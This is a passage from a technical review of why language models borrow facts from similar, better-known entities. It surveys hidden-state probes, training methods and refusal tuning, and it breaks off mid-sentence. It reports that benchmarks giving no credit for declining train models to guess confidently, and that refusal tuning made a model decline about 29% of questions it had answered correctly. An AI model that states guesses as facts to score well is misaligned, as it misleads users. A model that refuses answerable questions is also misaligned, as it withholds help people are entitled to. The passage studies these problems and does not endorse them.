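The last case is the closest to a language model, which has to both remember individual facts and use patterns. A model that never expected a Petrov to be Russian would be harder to mislead but worse at prediction.

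The proof connects kernel regression to neural networks with extremely wide layers, under particular training conditions. Real language models differ from these networks, so the theorem explains the experiments but doesn't prove that real models must behave the same way. It also covers only detectors based on the model's confidence in its answer. A model could be confident in an answer and still contain a separate signal that the name is unfamiliar, like the unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. In the surname experiments, though, linear probes on hidden states also did worse as ρ rose.

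### Which errors each study covers

Errors about obscure people look easy to detect in Cheang and colleagues' results but nearly impossible to detect in the surname experiment, mainly because the questions covered different kinds of fact.

Cheang and colleagues deliberately left out relations whose answers a model could often guess from surface patterns, such as country of citizenship. An unfamiliar surname gives almost no information about a person's birthday and doesn't identify their father. A model with no other information spreads its probability over many dates or names, and that uncertainty is easy to detect. The surname experiment, by contrast, builds a strong clue into the name. The 1% figure for associated errors therefore applies to questions about parents, spouses and birthdays. The rate may be much higher for birthplaces, nationalities or native languages.

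Cheang and colleagues' attention test would probably classify a surname error as "associated", because blocking the subject's tokens also hides the surname. So the two studies agree that an answer can depend strongly on a person's name even when the model knows nothing about the person.

They cover the four routes to a borrowed fact unevenly:

| Route | Cheang and colleagues | *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* |
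|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Probably some of the associated errors | SimpleQA answers, grouped by co-occurrence |
| Shared name | No separate test | People with altered middle names |
| Usual answer | Guesses that hardly depend on the subject | Default answers linked to a surname |
| Donor in the prompt | No test | No test |

Neither study tests a strong default answer that ignores the subject, such as "New York City" for an unfamiliar event. Such an error would count as unassociated, but the model would give it a high probability, unlike a random birthday, so the good scores for unassociated errors may not apply to it. Both teams also trained models to refuse and had trouble with the same kinds of error.

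### Probes that read the answer as it appears

Cheang and colleagues' probes read the model's state before it writes an answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token while the model writes. They generated long answers full of names, dates and citations, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each item as supported or not. A person agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. The simplest probe computes

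risk = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the token's hidden state near the top of the model, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A stronger version also makes small adjustments to the model itself.

The simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and the stronger probe had 0.90. A version of semantic entropy had 0.71. The two probes reached 0.95 and 0.98 on TriviaQA. These results are some of the best evidence that internal detection works, and they come from a much larger model than Cheang and colleagues used.

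The researchers designed the probes mainly to catch invented entities, such as a court case that never took place. They note that many factual errors are false relationships between real entities, so there is no single invented item to detect. Most substitution errors are of this kind. Harvard and Korvin's co-author both exist, and the only mistake is the link between Harvard and Korvin.

The TriviaQA result suggests that the probes can catch some of these errors anyway, since wrong answers to trivia questions are often the names of real people or places. A state read during the answer may contain more information than one read before it, or more training examples may make a better probe. In either case, a probe could do better than Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 on associated errors. Obeso and colleagues did not sort their TriviaQA errors by dependence on the subject, so we can't tell from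 their results whether one does.

Even a probe with high scores may not give useful warnings. On long answers, a probe set to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities found only about 70% of the unsupported ones. In another test, Llama stopped and said it didn't know whenever a token's risk was too high. Reducing errors substantially this way also removed about half of the correct answers.

*HalluSAE*, a detector from 2026, uses sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B, choosing those that favour the wrong answer over the right one. Two of these features seem closely related to substitution. One was most active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and the other when it confused Tolkien with Rowling or Jobs with Gates. Nine of the ten examples that activated the first feature most strongly were errors, as were all ten for the second.

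These labels suggest that a model might have a recognisable state when it mixes up entities, but the evidence is thin. The researchers picked the features partly because nearly all of the features' strongest examples were errors. Both people in each pair are famous, so the examples don't show what happens when one is obscure. The full detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on data like its training set. Half of the errors in that data involved entities and half numbers, but the main results combine them into a single score.

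van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how concentrated each attention head was:

concentration = log *T* − entropy of the attention

An attention head scores higher when it concentrates its attention on fewer tokens. With *T* tokens available, the score ranges from 0 for a head that attends equally to all of them to log *T* for a head that attends to only one, which is about 2.1 for eight tokens. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, a probe using these scores had AUROCs of about 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

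The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because misconceptions can produce confident errors, but the sample contained only 216 questions. Van Dijk also notes that concentrated attention reflects confidence, not necessarily correctness. If a model concentrates on a misleading surname, the score could be just as reassuring as if it had concentrated on a useful detail.

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, switched off the MLPs in the group of layers that contributed most to factual answers and measured how much the probability of each word fell. The drop was larger for names and numbers than for words such as "the", and unusually large drops occurred more often at false words than at true ones. Some errors may thus rely more heavily than usual on the layers that recall facts, which would make them detectable even if the model is confident.

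Using this signal to steer models away from risky words raised the factual accuracy score for biographies from 47.1 to 67.2 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 47.0 to 47.9 with Mistral and from 40.7 to 40.8 with Qwen. An error signal that works well in one model may therefore be of little practical use in another.

### Whether a probe works on unfamiliar errors

Obeso and colleagues have the strongest evidence that probes transfer. A probe trained with one model usually had an AUROC on another model's text within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. Llama-3.3-70B's stronger probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on mathematics problems, although it was trained on names and facts.

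*H-Neurons* (2025) also reports consistent results from classifiers trained on the activity of a small set of neurons in six models. The classifiers worked on familiar questions, questions from other fields, and questions about things that do not exist.

Other results are less encouraging. In the *HalluSAE* comparison, SAPLMA, an older hidden-state probe, fell from an AUROC of 0.79 on the dataset it had trained on to 0.64 on TriviaQA. *HalluSAE*'s own detector fell from 0.93 to 0.80. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that one score based on hidden states reached 0.92 for severe errors in mathematics, while the best score for severe errors in history reached only 0.75. Severe errors were also easier to detect than mild ones, and two of the scores reached 0.94 and 0.96 for irrelevant answers. A borrowed fact is usually relevant and of the right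 type, so it may be among the harder errors to detect.

Detectability can also differ between models given the same question. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sorts wrong answers into two types, one easier to detect than the other. The models LLaDA and Dream both answered the same 347 prompts wrongly, but their errors were of different types on 57% of them. Researchers therefore can't assume that if one model's error on a question is hard to detect, another model's will be too.

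A probe trained mostly on unassociated errors could perform well in all of these tests and still miss borrowed facts if few of the test errors were borrowed, because an overall score mostly reflects the most common kind of error. In Cheang and colleagues' data, unassociated errors outnumber associated ones by five to one.

### Separate scores for borrowed facts

None of these detectors has a separate score for errors with a confirmed donor. *When the Wrong Key Wins* comes closest. It uses Hu and colleagues' questions, which ask a model to choose between two similar scientists, and reports separate results for questions where other tests showed that the model had the relevant knowledge. A wrong choice on these questions is more likely to come from a misleading association than from a missing fact.

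In one of their examples, the prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars, and the candidates are Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that the model associates Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton, even though both men recorded for the label.

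Their detector replaces the input vectors of one phrase in the prompt with an average vector, which removes the phrase's meaning but keeps its position. It then measures how much this changes the chosen answer's lead over the other candidate. Removing phrases about a scientist's awards, education or work changed the lead by an average of 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so a large change isn't by itself a sign of error.

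The detector removes an influential phrase and tests the rest of the prompt again. If "Warner Bros. Records" caused the error, removing it should give the clue about the All-Stars more influence and make Stewart a more likely answer. If the model had chosen Stewart correctly because of the All-Stars clue, removing that clue should leave no answer clearly favored. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns. CoDA also removes words from prompts, but does so to correct the answer.

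These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA, a hidden-state probe | 0.67 |
| Best hidden-state detector tested | 0.73 |
| Removing phrases | 0.91 |
| Fact-checker that compares both scientists' profiles | 0.93 |

The hidden-state results are close to Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 for associated errors, although the questions were different and were sorted differently. This agreement makes it more likely that ordinary probes really are weak at detecting these errors. The removal method also transferred well. After training only on scientists, it scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, while SAPLMA scored 0.61.

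Even this set of questions mixes several kinds of error. When the researchers classified the errors, about 57% seemed to come from a distracting association, 26% from unstable answers and 15% from missing knowledge. The score of 0.91 covers all these errors together.

The method also needs a rival answer. The questions about scientists supply one, but a question about where Korvin works does not. For some other datasets, the researchers used a language model to generate an alternative. If it generated Oxford when the right answer was Tromsø, removing phrases might show which of two wrong universities the model favors without revealing the error. Testing every phrase twice also takes many runs of the model, though shortcuts that tested only the most promising phrases kept most of the accuracy.

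In these questions the donor appears in the prompt, as it did for Zhu and colleagues' shopping agents, so the result may not apply to facts borrowed from the weights. To test that, researchers would need wrong answers about obscure people, and would have to confirm the donor for each one by changing the name, description or other suspected cue. They would also need correct answers about equally obscure people for comparison, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising fame.

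## Whether training on facts can keep similar entities apart

In the associative-memory example, either a stronger fact or a more distinct key would have let the model place Edda Korvin, the invented soil chemist, at Tromsø instead of Harvard. Training might provide either. A stronger fact helps only the person it describes, and nobody can write extra training text about every obscure person. But if training made keys more distinct by teaching the model to tie attributes more closely to names, the model might also improve on people who weren't in the extra training text.

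### Varied restatements

Repetition alone can do little to strengthen a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

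The model had read each biography about 540 times and could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of that score came from birthdays, which always followed the name directly. With the same amount of training, accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. Accuracy was 41% with five wordings in a fixed order, and 70% with five random orders of the same sentences.

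When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time after the model had read little more than the name. The probe succeeded just before the employer appeared, once the model had also read the birthday, birthplace, university and degree subject. The model had learned something like "the person with this birthday and this degree works at Meta", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only a name. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from the start.

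Besides strengthening the facts, varied wording therefore tied them to the person's name instead of the surrounding text. The model kept nearly everyone apart even though many names were similar, with each first name shared by about 250 people and each surname by about 100. But everyone appeared equally often in the training data, so the experiment had no famous people whose facts the model could give to obscure ones.

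### How celebrities can help obscure people

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a model on one biography each for 100,000 people and five varied biographies each for another 100,000, the "celebrities". They fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on the people with one biography was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% for a model trained without celebrities, although the text about those people was identical. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

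The celebrities' biographies seem to have helped the model learn how to store a biography. In probing tests, the obscure people's attributes had also become more closely tied to their names. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books, the model still recalled the obscure people's biographies poorly. The gain was also smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only the celebrities' sentences came in random order.

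*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. The researchers trained a model with 44 million parameters on similar biographies and found that it learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was overall, and predicted everyone's birthplace from those frequencies. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals.

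During this plateau, the model's attention shifted towards names. To test whether this shift mattered, the researchers restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Seeing some people often probably helps the model build its recall circuit early, and it can then use that circuit for everyone.

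The drawback to this benefit is that once the circuit exists, the model learns about the rarest people most slowly. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training first on a small group and then on everyone equally. Facts about a famous person can thus help the model learn about an obscure one during training and still interfere with recall later. Neither study tested for that interference, because the researchers assigned attributes at random and did not make any obscure person resemble a particular celebrity.

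### Learning statements and questions together

The order of training can matter as much as the wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's model scored 9.7% when they trained it on all the biographies before any questions. When they instead mixed questions about half of the people with the biographies from the start, it scored 86.6% on the other half, still with only one biography per person.

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with three existing models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters and 10,000 invented people. Mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher than two-stage training on questions about people who appeared in the training biographies but not in the training questions. Models trained either way learned the biographies and the training questions, so the difference was in how well they used the stored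 facts to answer new questions.

The researchers compared the hidden state just before an attribute in a biography with the hidden state for a question about the same attribute, looking only at the part of each state relevant to recall. For people's occupations, the two states were similar enough for recall in 76% of cases after mixed training of the Llama model and 20% after two-stage training. They also trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the hidden states. After mixed training, the classifiers were 82% as accurate with just a name and a phrase such as "was involved in work as" as they were with the whole preceding biography. After two-stage training, the figure was 48%.

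Mixed training thus seems to tie a fact to the subject and the relation, which are all that a question provides. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues call their evidence causal, but they did not directly change the similarity of the hidden states and check whether recall changed. They also did not check whether the wrong answers were facts about other people.

### Leaving out common associations

Another approach is to train the model without the facts that are easy because their subject and answer often appear together. Kang and Choi fine-tuned GPT-J on facts from their test collection after removing the 10%, 30% or 50% in which the answer was most strongly associated with the subject. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it after removing the same number of facts at random.

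They then tested both versions on the full original training set. The "debiased" model recalled rare facts better and frequent ones worse. Memorisation alone would produce roughly this result because, with half of the facts removed, the debiased model had been trained on nearly all of the rarest facts and few of the most frequent, while the other model had been trained on about half of each.

Facts outside the training set are a better test of whether the model had come to depend less on co-occurrence. The two versions performed about equally well on these facts, however rare they were. Debiased fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved recall of the facts it included without changing how the model recalled others. Removing more of the frequent facts made the model noticeably worse at recalling them and barely improved its recall of rare ones.

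### Facts that the text never states directly

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) changed the text so that a model could not get the answer from co-occurrence. They invented countries, their capitals and the animals the capitals were famous for. One set of texts stated each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."

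The other set stated facts through a temporary clue. With real names, one of these texts would say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green. All three cities appear with France equally often, so a model has to connect France to Paris through the colour. These are the percentages of correct answers from LLaMA 3 8B after fine-tuning:

| Test | Direct statements | Temporary clues | Direct statements with active forgetting |
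|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 71.3 |
| Question combining two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 | 51.2 |

Models trained on direct statements answered simple questions perfectly but seem to have learned little more than which words go together. They gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as the 70-billion-parameter version scored 42.5% on multiple choice after training on direct statements and 100% after training on temporary clues. For real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the clues also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6% on questions that combined several facts.

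The researchers undid the fine-tuning one layer at a time to find which layers held what the models had learned. After training on direct statements, answers to simple questions depended mostly on the middle layers, while answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. This led to active forgetting, the method in the last column. The researchers fine-tune the model on direct statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original values, and fine-tune the whole model again. Resetting removes the word associations that had made the training text easy to predict, so the lower layers have to learn more.

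Training only the lower layers from the start did not produce the same gains. But the comparison doesn't include a second round of fine-tuning without the reset, so extra training may explain part of the improvement. The gains on real facts were also smaller, at about two to five points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The temporary clues come closest of these methods to training a model to separate an entity from its rivals, because the rivals appear in the same text. A developer could write similar texts about Korvin that mention both Harvard and Tromsø and include a clue pointing to Tromsø. But Zhang, Li and Wu tested only facts they had taught, and none of their invented cities was more famous than the others.

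### What new facts do to old ones

Teaching a model a rare fact can damage its answers about other entities. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in an early controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, answered them under ten different prompts. If the model never gave the right answer, even in repeated random samples, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

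The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. The researchers summarised the effect in a formula:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

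*K* is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. Suppose half of the training examples are unknown. If the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, the formula predicts an accuracy of nearly 41%. Once it has learned the unknown examples too, the prediction falls to about 36%.

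The model also became worse at recalling facts that it had previously recalled very reliably. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had originally answered correctly under every prompt. After the same training on facts it had recalled less reliably, it correctly answered 97.5% of them. The effect also appeared in seven relations that were not in the training data, though it was weaker there, with the formula's coefficient for unknown facts at −3.0.

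A lower score doesn't show where the wrong answers came from. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that an answer learned from one fact can spread to other questions. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. They tested each text in a separate experiment, adding it to 20 to 40 consecutive training batches and measuring how the keyword's probability changed in other contexts.

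One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The researchers measured this spread, which they call priming, as

priming = the average over unrelated prompts of *p*(keyword after training) / *p*(keyword before training)

If the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.01% to 1% after "The color of sand typically is", that prompt would contribute a ratio of 100. Priming was strong when the model had originally given the keyword a probability below about 0.1% in the new text, and weak when the probability was higher. The same threshold appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Priming mainly affected prompts on the same theme as the keyword, so "vermilion" affected prompts about colours much more than prompts about jobs.

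In these experiments, the donor was a recent, surprising fact instead of a famous one. This fits the associative-memory account, in which a training example has a larger effect when the model doesn't expect the answer. If a developer taught a model that Korvin works at Tromsø, the model might place other chemists there too. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues reduced priming by 50% to 95% with two methods, and the models still learned the new text. One method expands the text with "stepping stones", as they call them, and the other discards the largest parameter changes.

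### A little familiar material at the end

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* tested whether new facts make a model pay less attention to the name in a question. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. In some versions, they replaced the people in the questions about one attribute with people the model had never encountered. These are the percentages of correct answers about that attribute for the familiar people in the test:

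| Attribute | Fine-tuned on familiar people | Fine-tuned on unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 |
| Year of death | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Degree subject | 51.9 | 24.4 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 |

Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three points. The pattern was the same with real facts, and models of up to 32 billion parameters also lost much of their accuracy. Keeping some familiar people in the questions about the affected attribute reduced the loss. A small set of entirely unfamiliar people could lower accuracy more than a larger set that included both familiar and unfamiliar people.

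The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After the researchers taught the model a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, accuracy fell by 26% on the same task, by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (such as whether a birth year was even instead of odd), and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. The model may have learned to respond to the wording of the question more than to the person's name, which would also make it more likely to give a common answer.

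The researchers tested whether weaker attention caused the errors by penalising changes to the attention layers' output during fine-tuning. Errors about the affected attribute became much less common. But the penalty also limited how much the model could change overall, which could have protected its old facts in other ways. For the other attributes and for real facts, the model attended even less to names with the penalty than without it.

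The repair, KnownPatch, moves a small number of questions about familiar people to the end of fine-tuning, after all the questions about unfamiliar people. When the familiar questions made up 20% of the data, the model did almost as well as one trained only on familiar people. It also did better than a model trained on the same questions in random order, so the order mattered. Even 5% helped considerably. The patch also improved answers about an attribute for which it contained no familiar examples.

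Zucchet and colleagues found evidence that the cause was instead new facts overwriting old ones in the MLPs. When they fine-tuned their small model on new people, it forgot many old facts within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Its attention patterns barely changed, and the researchers reproduced the main effects in a simple network with no attention. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial forgetting.

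The two studies may have measured different kinds of damage. If fine-tuning had erased the facts about the test people, a few questions about *other* people could hardly have restored them. The success of KnownPatch suggests that many of those facts were still stored and that the model had become worse at retrieving them. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the old facts may have been damaged, so the model would have needed training on them again. The damage may have differed because one study fine-tuned an existing model on short questions and the other fine-tuned a much smaller one on full biographies.

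### People the training left out

Including celebrities in the training data, mixed training and KnownPatch all improved answers about people the fine-tuning questions didn't cover, but in each case the model had already been trained on the relevant facts about those people. These methods made stored facts easier to retrieve. They could help with questions about Korvin if the model had learned the fact about Tromsø but could not retrieve it from her name.

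None of these experiments measured how often an obscure person received a particular famous person's attribute. Researchers could test this more directly by inventing pairs of people with the same surname and profession, one appearing often in the training data and the other rarely. They would give half of the rare people several varied biographies and the others one each, then count how often the model gave a rare person their famous counterpart's attribute. If these errors fell only for the people with extra biographies, the training would have strengthened individual facts. If they also fell for the others, the model would probably have become better at keeping similar people apart.

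These methods cannot supply facts about people who appear in no training text. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on such people throughout its initial training. Once the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident false predictions about people it had not seen, although it was less confident about them than about people it had seen. The researchers had assigned attributes at random, so an unseen person's name gave no clue to the right answer. For these people, the only useful thing a model can learn from training is to decline to answer.

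## Whether training can teach a model to decline instead of borrowing

If 80% of the people named Petrov in a model's training data are Russian, the model may answer "Russian" when a user asks for the nationality of a Petrov who isn't in that data. The guess is reasonable given only the surname, but it will be wrong for about one unfamiliar Petrov in five, and the user can't tell that it came from the surname.

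The main fault is stating the guess as a fact about this person. Both "Probably Russian, judging by the surname" and "I don't know" would be honest. If the model must either give an unhedged answer or decline, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When answering pays

Let a right answer score 1 point, declining score 0, and a wrong answer cost *c* points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

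*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Answering pays if this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). For the Petrov guess, *p* is 0.8:

| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Confidence needed | Expected score of the Petrov guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 0.2 |
| 4 | Above 80% | 0.0 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −1.0 |

A trivia player might set *c* to 1 or less, but someone checking whether a job applicant has a criminal record should set it far above 9.

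The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its chance of being right, and a donor can make the two differ. In the invented example of Edda Korvin, Harvard's logit was one higher than Tromsø's. If those were the only candidates, the model would give Harvard a probability of 73%. Under the rule at *c* = 1, it would then answer Harvard, which is wrong.

The rule can fail even when the model's confidence is accurate on average. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions with 90% confidence in each answer. In 900 of them, the right answer has no strong competing answer, and the model gets 864 right. In the other 100, the model usually gives a donor's attribute instead and gets only 36 right. In total, it answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly, which matches its 90% confidence.

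At *c* = 3 the model should answer everything. It gains 756 points on the ordinary questions and loses 156 on the other 100. Declining those 100 would have avoided the loss, but the model is as confident about them as about the rest. Raising *c* above 9 doesn't help, because the model then declines all 1,000 questions, including the 864 ordinary ones it would have answered correctly.

### Why ordinary training produces guesses

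Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting if a program counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. On a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, they prove that

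error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen probability. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave such statements too much or too little total probability could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities.

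A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them. If the training text never mentioned it, a model can only guess whether a given date is true, and it will be wrong about half the time. Doubling that rate gives an error rate close to 100% when the model states a date.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species.

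In the theorem, the model's errors concern people who never appeared in its training data. The number of people mentioned once only indicates how many such people there are, and the model may recall the facts about those mentioned once perfectly. Real models could do worse, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can be trained on a single biography hundreds of times and still fail to answer questions about it.

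The guarantee is also weaker for small datasets. With a rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% after a million training examples and 18% after 100 million.

The theorem's main limitation for borrowed facts is that it assumes every right answer is random and unrelated to the others. That assumption fits birthdays but not nationalities, which a surname can suggest. The theorem also doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give.

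The paper's examples include both kinds of question. When asked for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew the date. When asked about his dissertation, which he wrote at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard and Llama at MIT. The dates look like guesses. The universities could be the models' usual answers for a computer scientist, but testing this would require asking the same question about other researchers.

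### Tests that reward guessing

The second half of the argument is about what happens after this initial training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". That sets *c* to 0, so even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is better than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. Training a model to do well on them therefore trains it to guess.

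"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer would lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points. This is the earlier rule solved for *c*. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

The argument about grading is plausible, but the evidence for it is a count of benchmarks. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with different penalties and compare how often they guess. Developers also use private tests and human ratings, which may reward caution more or less than the public benchmarks do.

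The theorem about initial training also does not imply that finished models must guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make a false statement, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. They also concede that a single penalty for all errors ignores how serious each one is. It would penalize getting Martin Bernklau's birthday wrong as heavily as falsely calling him a child molester.

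Penalties for wrong answers are less effective against borrowed facts that the model is confident about. A model told to answer only above 75% confidence can still give an obscure entity a famous one's attribute if it is 90% confident in the answer. Better grading should therefore remove low-confidence guesses, such as birthdays that change each time the model is asked, before it removes confident substitutions.

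### Training on examples of refusal

Refusal tuning gives the model examples to copy instead of scoring its answers. Developers collect questions that the model answers wrongly, replace the wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on these examples together with questions it answers correctly.

Cheang and colleagues tried to teach LLaMA-3-8B to decline, separating errors that depend strongly on the subject (associated) from errors that hardly depend on it (unassociated). They trained one version of the model on 1,000 unassociated errors and another on 1,000 associated ones. Both versions also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which stayed unchanged. The test used 200 examples of each kind.

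The version trained on unassociated errors declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. The last two figures are practically the same, given 200 examples in each group. So when an answer depended strongly on the subject, this training made the model decline about as often whether the answer was right or wrong.

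Training directly on associated errors did little better. That version declined 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden states. The hidden states behind unassociated errors are similar enough that a model can learn a common pattern and decline when it appears, but those behind associated errors share no such pattern. However, 1,000 examples is a small training set, and a larger or more varied one might contain a pattern that did not show up in this experiment.

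Refusal tuning also changes the mixture of errors. Applying the refusal rates of the version trained on unassociated errors to Cheang and colleagues' full dataset, and assuming that its other answers stay the same, gives the following:

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 71% | 49% |
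| Share of errors that are associated | 16% | 43% |

The model becomes much more reliable but loses over 1,000 correct answers. Its remaining errors are also more likely to be confident ones, which are hard for a detector to catch.

### Refusal when a surname predicts the answer

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* adds refusal examples to its experiments with invented people, whose surnames predict their attributes with an adjustable strength ρ. Fine-tuning included questions about people absent from the training biographies, with "I don't know" as the answer. The researchers then tested the models on 5,000 people from the biographies who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions, and on 5,000 new people. They drew the new people's names from the same distribution so that a model couldn't succeed by declining whenever a name looked unusual.

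As ρ rose, the models declined less often for unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Both effects appeared at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and larger models were no more resistant. Most people use models much larger than these.

The drop in refusals fits the detection results, since unknown people become hard to tell from known ones. The drop in recall is stranger, because at high ρ a model could score well by always giving the surname's usual value. The refusal examples may have taught the models to decline for some of the known people too. The accuracy scores alone can't confirm this, because they don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

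As in the detection experiments, every answer about an unknown person counts as a failure. But under the answer-or-decline rule, when ρ = 0.9, giving the surname's usual value is worthwhile if *c* is below 9. Letting the models say "probably Kazan" would distinguish a useful guess from an unsupported statement of fact.

### Rewarding the model for declining

Reinforcement learning could use the scoring rule as its reward. The model answers, a checker awards 1, 0 or −*c* points, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that places Korvin at Harvard would lose *c* points however confident it was, so it might learn that its confidence is less reliable on some kinds of question.

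But the model can apply that lesson to a person it hasn't been trained on only if it has some internal sign that the answer is borrowed, and the refusal experiments suggest that any such sign is weak. Checking is also an obstacle, because someone or something has to look up every claim, and claims about obscure people are the hardest to look up.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced the checker with probes on the model's hidden states. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and they trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Their method works as follows:

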